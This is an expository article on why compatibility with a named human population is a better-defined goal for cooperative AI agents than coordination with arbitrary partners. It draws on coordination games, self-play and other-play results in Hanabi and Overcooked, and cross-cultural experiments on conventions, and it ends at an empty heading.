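# Human compatibility as a better-posed target than coordination with arbitrary partners

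## Coordination, conventions and unknown partners

In research on cooperative artificial intelligence, human compatibility means that an AI agent scores well with partners drawn from a stated population of people, such as the drivers of one country or the players of one online card game. An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. Human compatibility matters when an agent shares a task with people its designers cannot train or instruct, as when a self-driving car shares a road with human drivers.

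A more ambitious goal would be an agent that works well with any partner, but this faces an obstacle that better engineering does not remove. In many shared tasks, the right action depends on what the partner does, and different partners do opposite things. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on several players' choices, offers a very small example.

### Which side of the road

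Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road can each keep to the left or to the right. If they choose the same side, they pass safely and each receives a payoff of 1. If they choose different sides, they collide and each receives 0. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game because the players always receive the same amount. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this game as the central example in the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book on convention.

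Two drivers meeting on a road coordinate perfectly if both keep left or both keep right, and the payoffs favour neither option. But a driver from a left-keeping country and a driver from a right-keeping country will collide every time if each follows the habit that works flawlessly at home. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If one driver keeps left with probability p and the other independently keeps left with probability q, they match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is one half when both toss a fair coin.

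A strategy, usually called a "policy" in machine-learning papers, is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation that can arise, possibly by choosing among actions at random. A partner distribution gives the probability that an agent meets each possible partner strategy. A best response is the strategy that scores highest with a given partner or partner distribution.

Suppose 70 of every 100 oncoming drivers keep left. An agent that always keeps left then scores 0.7 on average, and one that always keeps right scores 0.3. An agent that copies the population by keeping left 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. So the best response is to side with the majority, and imitating the population does worse. If only 30 in 100 keep left, the best response is to keep right. If the population splits evenly, every strategy scores 0.5.

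Real roads are different because drivers have a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's analysis, on which a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers general conformity so long as nearly everyone else conforms. There must also be an alternative that would have served in the same way, which makes the convention arbitrary. The preference for conformity keeps the convention going, because a driver who switches sides alone is likely to crash. Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

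Machine-learning researchers use the word "convention" more loosely, to mean one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, which each agent follows because the others do. They assume nothing about what the agents believe. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call conventions a convenient abstraction for discussing trained agents that contain no explicit list of them. A convention can also have people do different things. When a telephone call drops, one person should ring back and the other should wait, because if both ring, both get a busy signal.

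### Perfect with a copy, useless with a stranger

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program acts, receives a score, and adjusts its strategy to score more. In self-play, the agent trains with copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the aim of self-play as finding the pair of strategies (π¹, π²) that maximises J(π¹, π²), where J is the expected total score when the two play together, so the formula does not measure how well either strategy would score with other partners.

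On the road this has an awkward result. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Self-play will settle on swerving left or on swerving right, and which one it settles on is a matter of luck. Say that a designer runs the driving game through self-play twice. Run A happens to end with agents that keep left and run B with agents that keep right. The payoffs to the two players are then:

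| | Partner from run A (keeps left) | Partner from run B (keeps right) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent from run A (keeps left)** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent from run B (keeps right)** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The cells where an agent meets its own copy hold self-play scores, which are perfect. The other two cells hold cross-play scores, which measure how an agent does with separately trained partners, and these are zero. If each side is equally likely, then over many training runs, agents from separate runs will crash half the time. Failure is more likely when there are more options. Hu and colleagues describe two strangers who must pick the same one of ten identical levers and who succeed one time in ten. Self-play scores don't reflect these failures, because every run ends with a perfect score.

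Clashing conventions are only one possible cause of a low cross-play score. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists two others: training may have gone badly, or an agent may know a good strategy but fail in situations it never met during training. A guessing game illustrates the second. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, a light comes on whose number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always name the pet without a prior agreement. But if Bob trained only with an Alice who always presses the third button, he has seen only two of the lights and may guess wrongly when another comes on. Wider practice fixes that problem, but it can't settle which side of the road to drive on, because a driver who has practised on both sides still doesn't know which side the next stranger will take.

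### Why competition is more forgiving

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, and those programs do not collapse when they meet an unfamiliar opponent. The explanation lies in the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A player can ask, for each available strategy, what the most damaging opponent could do to it, and then pick the strategy whose worst case is best. This is a minimax strategy, and its value is

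v = max over own strategies of (min over opponent strategies of the expected payoff).

By construction, the strategy earns at least v on average against any opponent, and it may earn more against one who plays strangely or badly.

Players in a two-player zero-sum game also do not need to agree on which equilibrium to play. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but Bard and colleagues explain that they are interchangeable: an agent can play its half of one while the opponent plays half of another, and neither does worse. Treutlein and colleagues add that this holds at least against optimal opponents. Some optimal strategies may win more than others against weak opponents, but all guarantee the same minimum expected payoff.

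*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between competition and cooperation with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst and takes a branch where it expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent expects its human partner to choose well and takes the branch that leads to 8 points for both. The partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the lowest result available. The other player's errors help the agent in the competitive game but hurt it in the cooperative one, most of all when its plan depends on the partner not making them.

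A cooperative game also has a minimax value, computed by assuming that the partner is trying to minimize the agent's payoff. In the driving game, an agent can secure this value by tossing a coin, which avoids a crash in half of all encounters whatever the other driver does. But the minimax value is a poor target in a cooperative game. In a zero-sum game, v is also the most that an agent can expect against a perfect opponent, so the agent loses nothing by aiming for it. In the driving game, the minimax value is 0.5, while two drivers who share a convention get 1. Self-play does not guarantee even 0.5, since an agent that always keeps left scores 0 with a partner that always keeps right. A designer who wants more than the minimax value has to assume something about the partner.

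### Three targets, and one name used for two of them

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, posed it as a challenge to the field and compared it to strangers with no common language rushing to help an injured cyclist. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, identify three assumptions behind it. The agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot change how its teammates work, and everyone shares a common objective. Teammates may also have private aims, as long as these don't conflict with the common objective.

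Ad hoc teamwork aims for an agent that can cope with any teammate, but the test that Stone and colleagues propose covers only a chosen pool of teammates. Each teammate in the pool must belong to at least one team, drawn from that pool, that reaches a minimum expected score. The examiner draws a team from the pool, replaces one member at random with the candidate agent and records the result. After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool, though a different pool could reverse the ranking. Treutlein and colleagues observe that this setup amounts to learning a best response to a distribution over teammates.

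Zero-shot coordination, in the strict sense that Hu and colleagues gave it, concerns a more specific kind of unknown partner. Several designers agree on a learning method, but each trains an agent alone and cannot consult the others about the resulting strategies. The agents then meet and play at once, with no record of each other's past behaviour and no time to learn. Hu and colleagues give the example of cars from different manufacturers that meet in novel traffic. The partner is unknown but far from arbitrary, because its designer used the same method and also built it to work with strangers. Their proposal, other-play, looks for strategies that still work when the game is arbitrarily relabelled.

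When an agent coordinates with people, its partners have habits that existed before the agent did and that no training algorithm produced. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special form of ad hoc teamwork in which the pool of partners consists of human strategies, which are worth testing against because agents will meet them in the world.

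Papers use the term "zero-shot coordination" inconsistently, and many use it to mean coordination with people at first meeting. Hu and colleagues' own abstract gives humans as an example of novel partners, and *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses the broad sense in its title. Gessler and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They also explain why the two are conflated: if agents from separate training runs of one method cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work with people, so cross-play is an easy first check.

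The converse does not hold. A training method might produce cars that always slow to walking pace when they meet. Any two of them would pass each other safely, so the method would do well in the strict sense, but the same cars would be bad partners on a road where people keep right at full speed. A "zero-shot" score therefore means little unless we know who the partners were.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

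Much of the evidence on these questions comes from two games. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small grid kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or uses whatever is in front of it. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) notes that if both cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves. Both can see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty is in dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way. The original version has five kitchens, including Cramped Room, where the cooks collide easily, and Forced Coordination, where neither can serve a soup alone. In Forced Coordination,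 an idle partner therefore keeps the score at zero whatever the agent does.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, each of whom sees everyone's cards except their own. Bard and colleagues give the full rules. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card placed, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. The team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. If a played card doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing the third ends the game with a score of zero.

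Hints are too scarce to identify every card the team needs, so good players give them extra meaning. A person who hears that one of their cards is red may conclude that it is safe to play, because a teammate probably wouldn't have used a hint token on it otherwise. Carroll and colleagues mention trained agents that had settled on a different code, in which the hint "red" or "yellow" meant that the newest card was playable. Either code can work if the whole team uses it, but a person and an agent using different codes can lose all three lives even if each follows their own code correctly.

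## How naming a population of partners makes success definable

Suppose an agent and its partner must each say "heads" or "tails" at the same time, and they score a point only if the words match, as in the driving game. The agent will probably succeed with a human partner by saying "heads", because most people say "heads", but it has no reason to prefer either word if its partner could be anything. The case for aiming at human compatibility rests on this difference, which simple arithmetic can make exact.

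### Averaging over every possible partner

Proving anything about "any partner" requires a precise definition of the term. One option is to give every possible partner strategy equal weight. Suppose the game lasts T rounds, and in each round both players choose one of n words and score a point if they match. A deterministic partner, one that never chooses at random, is then a table that lists the partner's next word for every sequence of words the agent may have said so far.

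With two words and two rounds, the table has three rows: an opening word, a reply for when the agent opened with "heads", and a reply for when it opened with "tails". Each row can hold either word, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible partners. Say the agent opens with "heads". Four of the eight partners also open with "heads", and of those four, two will say "heads" next and two will say "tails". So the agent's chance in the second round is one half, and it would be the same if the partner had opened with "tails".

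Longer games work the same way. The table has 1 + n + n² + … + n^(T−1) rows, and counting every table once amounts to filling each row with a separate roll of a fair n-sided die. The sequence of past words grows every round, so play never comes back to a row it has already used. Nothing in the used rows bears on the next one. Therefore

P(partner's next word = agent's word, given everything so far) = 1/n

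in every round, and the expected total is T/n. An agent that repeats one word gets this score, and so does an agent that studies its partner's record with great care.

Under the uniform average, a partner who has said "heads" nine times in a row is no more likely to say "heads" than "tails" in the tenth round. For every table that continues the run, another is identical except that it has "tails" in the next row, and the uniform average gives both the same weight. Expecting the run to continue makes sense only if steady partners are more common than partners who switch after exactly nine rounds. That is a claim about which partners exist, and the uniform average rules it out.

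This is a no-free-lunch result, meaning that all strategies do equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible case. The tie is exact only if every match scores the same. If a match on one of the ten words scored 0.9 instead of 1, an agent that chose that word would average 0.09, while agents that chose other words would average 0.1. In an *Overcooked* kitchen where one cook can make soup alone, a competent cook should outscore an idle one with most partners. The limit applies to the part of a task that consists of matching a partner's choice.

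Requiring a guarantee with each partner separately doesn't help, because the most an agent can guarantee is the minimax value, which is 1/n here.

### Putting in the frequencies of real people

A partner distribution D, based on the partners an agent will actually meet, can replace the equal weights. If u(π, σ) is the expected score of agent strategy π with partner strategy σ, the agent's score with the population is

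J(π, D) = Σ D(σ) · u(π, σ),

summed over all partner strategies. Once someone fixes D, every candidate agent has one score, and the target is the candidate with the highest. Hu and colleagues make the same point in their survey of related work: if designers could predict accurately what people would do in every situation, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions.

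In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) described informal experiments in which people tried to match an unseen partner's choice. Of 42 people asked to choose heads or tails, 36 chose heads. With partners from a population like that, an agent that always says "heads" succeeds with probability 36/42, or about 0.86. As in the road example, imitating the population does worse, at (6/7)² + (1/7)², or about 0.76. Two people from the population also match with probability about 0.76, so the best response, always saying "heads", coordinates with people better than they coordinate with each other. Later, more formal experiments, including those in *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), found high rates of coordination when the options had meaningful labels.

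Schelling also tried a version in which the players' interests differ. If both choose heads, player A gets $3 and player B gets $2, and if both choose tails the prizes are reversed. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's. An agent in B's position that knows how often people in A's position chose heads should also choose heads, which earns it $2 × 16/22 = $1.45 on average. Choosing tails earns it $3 × 6/22 = $0.82. So knowing how often partners make each choice can be enough to determine an agent's best choice, even when the agent would have preferred a different convention.

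People are drawn to one option by what Schelling called a focal point, which he stressed depends on time, place and who the people are. Ordinary people lost in a circular area might meet at its centre, but only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. The wording of the task matters too. Schelling asked people to divide a $25 tax between incomes of $100 and $150 without consulting each other, and most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most split the tax equally. A designer therefore has to measure D for a stated population facing a stated task. A figure for "people" in general would mislead if the agent's task presents the choice differently.

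### Estimating the score from a sample

Nobody knows D exactly, but a designer can draw partners from the population, let each candidate agent play with them, and average the scores. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray from the true value. If scores lie between 0 and 1, and N partners are independent random draws from the population, then the measured average Ĵ satisfies

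P(|Ĵ − J| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

Suppose a designer has 100 candidate agents and tests them with 1,000 partners. The chance that at least one of the 100 estimates is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, 200 exp(−2000ε²). (This step is known as a union bound.) Setting the sum to 0.05 and solving gives

ε = √(ln 4000 / 2000) ≈ 0.064.

So with 95% confidence, all 100 estimates are within about 0.064 of their true values, or 1.6 points on Hanabi's 25-point scale. The candidate with the highest measured score may not be the best one, but its true score is at most 0.13 below that of the best. Because the number of candidates enters only through a logarithm, testing 10,000 of them would raise ε only to 0.080, but halving ε takes four times as many partners.

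If Schelling's 42 people had been a random sample, his count would be enough for a designer to choose between the two words. The same formula gives ε ≈ 0.21 for a single proportion from 42 random draws, which would put the true share choosing heads at 65% or higher. But Schelling called his sample informal, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

The bound also assumes that the population stays the same between the test and the agent's use. A sample of drivers taken before a country switched sides of the road would not show how people drive the day after. People who change their behaviour because of the agent also violate this assumption, and they are harder to account for. Theorists have proved separate impossibility results for some adaptive partners. The bound also requires independent draws, and a thousand games with ten people provide fewer than a thousand because games with the same person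 resemble each other. Finally, the designer has to fix the 100 candidates before the test, because an agent tuned on the test partners will score better with them than with anyone else.

A designer could also use a random number generator to sample the dice-rolling partners from the averaging argument. The estimates would be just as accurate, but every agent's estimated score would converge to 1/n. Sampling people is useful because their behaviour is regular enough for one agent to score higher than another.

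### How much of this depends on the partners being human

The algebra does not require the partners to be human. A population escapes the limit if, in some situation that play can reach, its next action is easier to predict than a uniformly random choice. For example, if half the partners always say "heads" and half always say "tails", the agent has a one-half chance of matching in the first round, but after hearing one word it can match every word that follows. Over ten rounds it expects 9.5 points out of 10. A fleet of identical delivery robots would also escape the limit.

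(Unequal weights alone are not quite enough. Suppose each of the eight partners in the two-round game had to give the same reply after "heads" as after "tails". Four of the tables would drop out, and if the other four were equally common, the agent would still have a chance of one half in each round.)

An agent that can adapt to its partners still benefits from data about people. Without that data, it could assume that simple partner strategies are more likely than complicated ones, watch its partner, and adapt. It would make few mistakes with steady partners. But this assumption is itself a partner distribution, one the designer has chosen without measuring anything. It also doesn't tell the agent what to do in the first round, because "always heads" and "always tails" are equally simple, and on the road a first-round mistake can cause a crash.

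One reason to choose people as the target is that they exist before the agent does, so a designer can sample them, which isn't possible with partners that nobody has built yet. Existing software can also be sampled, and more cheaply. The other reason is that it matters whether agents work well with people, whose strategies Dizdarević and colleagues call "inherently valuable". The choice of people thus rests partly on a value judgement, which someone has to make before the mathematics can be applied.

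Including a human does not by itself remove the limits on collaboration, as a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) confirms. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, they consider two or more parties, such as a doctor and a program, who each state the probability that a patient has a disease. Each party is calibrated, so that, for example, nine in ten of the patients to whom the doctor gives a probability of 90% have the disease. A collaboration rule turns their probabilities into a "yes" or "no". Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every setting. They prove that every reliable deterministic rule just follows one fixed party, except possibly when another party is completely certain.

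A made-up group of 15 patients shows how sensible rules go wrong:

| Patients | Doctor's probability | Program's probability | How many have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

Both parties are calibrated. Of the ten patients the doctor gives a 0.9 probability of being ill, nine are ill, and of the five the doctor gives 0.4, two are ill. The same holds for the program. If each answers "yes" above one half and "no" below it, each is right about 12 patients. A rule that trusts whichever party is more confident answers "yes" for both of the patients they disagree about, and is right about only 11. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. A rule that answers "no" whenever the parties disagree would be right about 13, but the calibrated probabilities give no reason to choose that rule, and it could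 be the wrong one in another hospital.

Knowing that one party in this example is human doesn't help, because the theorem covers every possible joint distribution of cases, predictions and outcomes, and the designer doesn't know which one holds. Peng and colleagues show that methods for combining predictions can succeed if either the parties' errors are independent, which nobody can generally ensure for a person and an algorithm, or someone has learned the joint distribution of predictions and outcomes from data. This argument differs from the averaging argument because it concerns worst-case guarantees rather than conventions, but the remedy is much the same. The designer needs records of these particular people doing this particular task.

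Such records may also show that no agent can do well. If partners split evenly between heads and tails, no amount of data will raise an agent's expected score for a single round above 0.5. In one of Schelling's experiments, 15 people had to pick a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads. Eleven chose the house, and the other four each chose a different crossroads. An agent that goes to the house does well with this group. If all 15 had each chosen a different crossroads, success would have been just as well defined, but an agent could have met at most one of them.

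### Assuming that partners train by the same method

Treutlein and colleagues use the ten levers to show what a designer gives up by treating the population as fixed. Players now score 1 if they both pull the same one of nine levers, and 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Separate self-play runs settle on different levers among the nine, so the best response to a population of such agents is to pull any of those nine and succeed one time in nine. But if the designer could influence both players, both could pull the tenth lever, which is the only one with a different reward, and score 0.9 every time.

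Other-play, the method of Hu and colleagues, finds that solution without any data about partners. A relabelling φ renames the actions and situations of a game without changing how it works. Other-play trains a pair of strategies for the average score

J_OP(π) = average over all φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

so that each player has to succeed with a partner whose labels may be scrambled. In the lever game, φ can swap the nine equal levers among themselves but must leave the odd one alone. Pulling one of the nine therefore averages 1/9, or 0.11, and pulling the odd one averages 0.9.

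In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues' other-play method shuffled them during training. With one base method, this raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25. With a stronger version, which also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable, the score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed near 24 in every case. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points already scored when a team lost its third life. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on 3 and equally well on 2. This is good evidence about these two agents and the members of one club, but weaker evidence for the method, since only one agent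 of each kind took part.

Other-play doesn't guarantee such a result with people, as the heads-or-tails game shows. Swapping the two words leaves the payoffs unchanged, so other-play has to treat them alike, and every strategy scores 0.5. An agent can score 0.86 with Schelling's respondents, but only by using the labels, which other-play ignores.

The assumption of a shared method is also hard to state precisely. Treutlein and colleagues formalised it as the label-free coordination problem. Each designer receives the same game with its parts randomly renamed, trains a team on it and keeps one member. The kept members then play together. Treutlein and colleagues found a counterexample to Hu and colleagues' informal proof that other-play was the best method for this situation. The counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. A match scores 1, a mismatch scores −1, and each player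 sees the other's first choice before the second round.

The players can only guess in the first round, which is worth 0 on average. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan earns 1 in the second round after a match and 0 on average after a mismatch, so its expected total is 0.5, and other-play rates the two plans equally. But if one designer's agent repeats and the other's switches, they mismatch in the second round whenever they matched in the first. Their expected total is then −0.5, which is worse than the 0 they would average by choosing at random in both rounds. In the experiments of Treutlein and colleagues, some training runs produced agents that repeat and others produced agents that switch.

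A tie-breaking rule solves this. If all the designers use the same function to rank the strategies that other-play rates equally, they all pick the same plan, and Treutlein and colleagues prove that this is optimal for the label-free problem. They find it unsatisfactory, though, because the ranking can be arbitrary, and zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary agreements. Designers who can agree on a ranking could presumably have agreed directly on a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that designers share only high-level ideas, and no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, which leaves the revised problem without a formal definition. *Noisy ZSC* questions another assumption, that all the agents know exactly what game they are playing and know that the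 others know it. In most real situations, agents have different models of the world.

### Guarding against the worst mix of partners

A more cautious designer may have a pool of possible partners but no idea how common each one is. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, let an imaginary adversary choose the mix. If β is a probability distribution over a finite set of training partners and U(π, β) is the agent's average score under it, they look for the strategy that achieves

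max over π of (min over β of U(π, β)).

This strategy scores at least as much under any other mix of the same partners as it does under the worst mix. If one partner always says "heads" and another always says "tails", the worst mix for a single round is an even split, and the score is again the minimax value of 0.5. Accepting that score with Schelling's respondents would lose 0.36 points per game.

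The adversary can also choose partners with whom nobody could score. To discourage this, Villin and colleagues consider a version based on regret, the gap between the agent's score with a partner and the best score anyone could get with that partner. A partner with whom nobody could score causes no regret, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one. The drawback is that the designer needs extra computation to find or approximate a best response to every partner in the pool.

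They tested both versions on three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. The pool held nine simple strategies, such as always defecting and copying the partner's last move. The agent trained for the worst-case score got at least 3 points with every partner, while the best response to an even mix of them got as few as 2. But the worst-case agent averaged only 7.69 points, against 8.54 for the best response. Its training had concentrated on the partner who always defects, so it strongly favoured defection and had learned little about how to play with a partner who cooperates. With 512 new partners that closely resembled the original nine, the worst-case agent also had a slightly higher average, 8.34 against 8.07.

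In a cooking game much like *Overcooked*, the worst-case agent did far better than an agent trained on an even mix of partners. Its lowest score with any training partners was 225, compared with 97, and its average was 267, compared with 210. By definition, a best response to the even mix has the highest possible average under that mix, so the agent that averaged 210 was not one. At least part of the worst-case agent's advantage must therefore come from the adversary's choice of partners making training more effective, and that part is little evidence for the value of caution as a goal.

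With new partners trained in the same way from different random starting points, the worst-case agent's lowest score dropped from 225 to 66, still about twice the lowest score of the agent trained on an even mix. Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for unfamiliar partners, but only for those that resemble a partner in the pool. If, in every state, the action probabilities of the new partners and the old ones differ by less than ε in total, the guaranteed score falls by at most εT²r/2, where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward per step. In a game of 100 steps with rewards of up to 1, an ε of 0.01 takes 50 points off the guarantee, out of a possible 100. With worst-case training, the designer therefore doesn't have to estimate how common each kind of partner is, but the pool still has to contain partners very similar to those the agent will meet. All the partners in these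 experiments were programs, and a designer whose agent will work with people would have to find out how those people behave before filling the pool.

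## Which people count, and how much they differ

Coordination with any possible partner is too broad a target, and compatibility with people in general may be too broad as well, because conventions differ between groups. British drivers keep left and French drivers keep right, and a sample that mixed them would not accurately describe driving in either country. So a designer who wants to find out how people behave has to decide which people to study.

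The objection is right about the word "people". Schelling's experiments showed that a partner distribution has to name a population and a task. It also needs a date, and someone has to decide how much weight each person gets. The date and small details of the task can affect how people behave. *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes* examined an online dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Indian participants were less generous with $10 than with $1 or $5, and less generous in the second year of the study than in the first. Neither change appeared among US participants. The stakes may have been worth more to the Indian participants, whose incomes tend to be lower. A designer using the Indian results would need to know the stake and the year.

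### A population that splits 70 to 30

Suppose 70% of an agent's partners always follow convention A, and the other 30% always follow convention B. The agent plays ten rounds with each partner and scores a point whenever their moves match. An agent that always plays A scores 10 with the majority and 0 with the minority, an average of 7. An agent that opens with A and then copies its partner's last move also scores 10 with the majority. With the minority, it misses the first round and matches in the other nine, so its average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7.

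Copying works here because these partners never change sides. If both players copied each other after a mismatch, they would swap sides forever. Copying also needs a second round, because the minority gets 0 again if partners meet only once.

| Agent | Average, ten rounds | Worse-served group, ten rounds | Average, one round | Worse-served group, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays A | 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
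| Opens with A, then copies | 9.7 | 9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Opens with a coin toss, then copies | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A separate agent for each group | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

A designer who cares about the average should open with A, and one who cares about the worse-served group should toss a coin. Further data about the partners will not settle which to choose. Over ten rounds the choice matters little, because the coin toss lowers the average by only 0.2 points out of 10. In a single round it lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.5, halving the majority's score so that the minority gets something.

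The weights can also change which convention the agent should play. Suppose each member of the minority uses the agent three times as often as each member of the majority. Then 90 of every 160 encounters involve convention B, so an agent that aims for the highest average in one round should play B if it counts encounters, but A if it counts each person once. The definition of a partner distribution favours counting encounters, but a public service might have good reason to count each citizen equally.

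Separate agents avoid this conflict if the designer knows each partner's group before play starts. If a label, such as the country on a number plate, identifies the convention correctly 90% of the time in both groups, the separate agents score 0.9 with each group in a single round. If the label is right only 70% of the time, they do no better on average than always playing A, although both groups now get 0.7.

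### Conventions and values

Real populations divide in this way. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, recruited over 1,000 online participants, mostly from India and the United States, for a game with three possible outcomes. According to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a news report on the study, two players could earn 30 cents each, or either one could earn 50 cents and the other 20. If they chose different outcomes, both got nothing.

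Most players chose the equal split, but participants in India chose the unequal ones significantly more often than Americans did. The Indian participants also responded more strongly when the experimenters prompted people to play unequally. People coordinated more often and earned more with partners from their own population. They also predicted their own population's choices better, and tended to expect the other population to play the same way.

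Settling for the 20-cent share can be sensible. If a player believes the partner will choose that split with probability r and the equal split with probability q, the two choices are worth 20r and 30q cents on average, so the smaller share pays better when r is more than 1.5 times q. With r = 0.5 and q = 0.3, for example, it earns 10 cents and the equal split earns 9. An agent that relies on an average over both countries could therefore choose the wrong split when its partner is Indian.

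Populations also differ in how many conventions they use. *Collectivism-individualism* compared Chinese and Israeli players in games where they had to match a partner's choice without communicating. The Chinese players relied on two main strategies and the Israelis on four, and the Chinese coordinated better. So the same agent design can do worse with one population simply because that population is less uniform.

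These are mostly differences in convention, although values may play a part. Lewis's definition of convention suggests a rough test, which is whether the person would switch if everyone else did. A French driver who moves to Britain starts keeping left and gives up nothing she cares about. But someone who thinks unequal pay is wrong might keep choosing 30 cents each and earn nothing. Jackson and Xing's game can't fully separate convention from values, because the equal split is both fair and an obvious choice to coordinate on.

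The distinction matters because an agent can follow a partner's convention without making anyone worse off, whereas people who disagree about values disagree about what should count as a good score. *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports experiments on differences that are closer to disagreements about values. Twelve field researchers ran bargaining and sharing games in 15 small-scale societies across 12 countries: three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn horticulturalists, four of nomadic herders and two of small-scale farmers. Players were anonymous to each other and played for substantial sums.

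One of the games was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive offer, but university students refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. Student proposers offer 40–45% on average. Even a selfish proposer would do better offering students an even split, which leaves the proposer with 50% of the sum if nobody refuses it, than offering 20%, which leaves 0.5 × 80 = 40% on average.

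With people who always accept 20%, the same proposer could keep 80%. An agent trained only to increase its own payoff would learn to offer less to people who accept less. That would be a best response in the technical sense, but few people would call it compatibility. Before collecting any data, the designer has to decide whether the score also includes the partner's payoff.

Henrich and colleagues found no society that behaved as the selfish model predicts, and much more variation between societies than earlier studies of students had found. Differences in how much societies relied on markets, and in how much daily life rewarded cooperation, explained a substantial part of this variation. Individual characteristics, such as age, sex and wealth, did not consistently explain how people played. A designer sorting partners into groups may therefore learn more from where people live and work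 than from their personal details.

Specifying where people live isn't always enough either, because people in the same area can coordinate differently. Brooks, Hoff and Pandey had men in India repeatedly play the Stag Hunt, in a study whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014). In this game, two players do best if both attempt a joint project, but a player who attempts it alone does badly, so not trying is safer. The 122 participants came from ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, according to Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor*. High-caste men were significantly less likely than low-caste men to end up cooperating. After attempting the project alone, they were also 29 percentage points less likely to keep trying. The researchers attribute this to high-caste men's tendency to see such a loss as an insult.

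That result matters for the copying agent, whose score of 9.7 holds only if one mismatch loses it one point and the partner then carries on as before. If a first mistake makes some partners stop cooperating, the agent loses more than one point, and the loss is larger in one group than in the other.

A group difference can also disappear during play. *Cooperation, decision time, and culture* analysed 13,560 decisions by 1,462 people (1,059 from the United States and 337 from India) in a repeated game about contributing to a shared fund. In the first round, American participants were highly cooperative and a majority of Indian participants were not. When their neighbours in the game had failed to cooperate, large majorities of both groups refused to cooperate. Knowing a partner's country would therefore have helped most at the start. An agent has to know about people's willingness to cooperate,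 even though it is not a convention in the left-or-right sense.

### Language models in place of a sample

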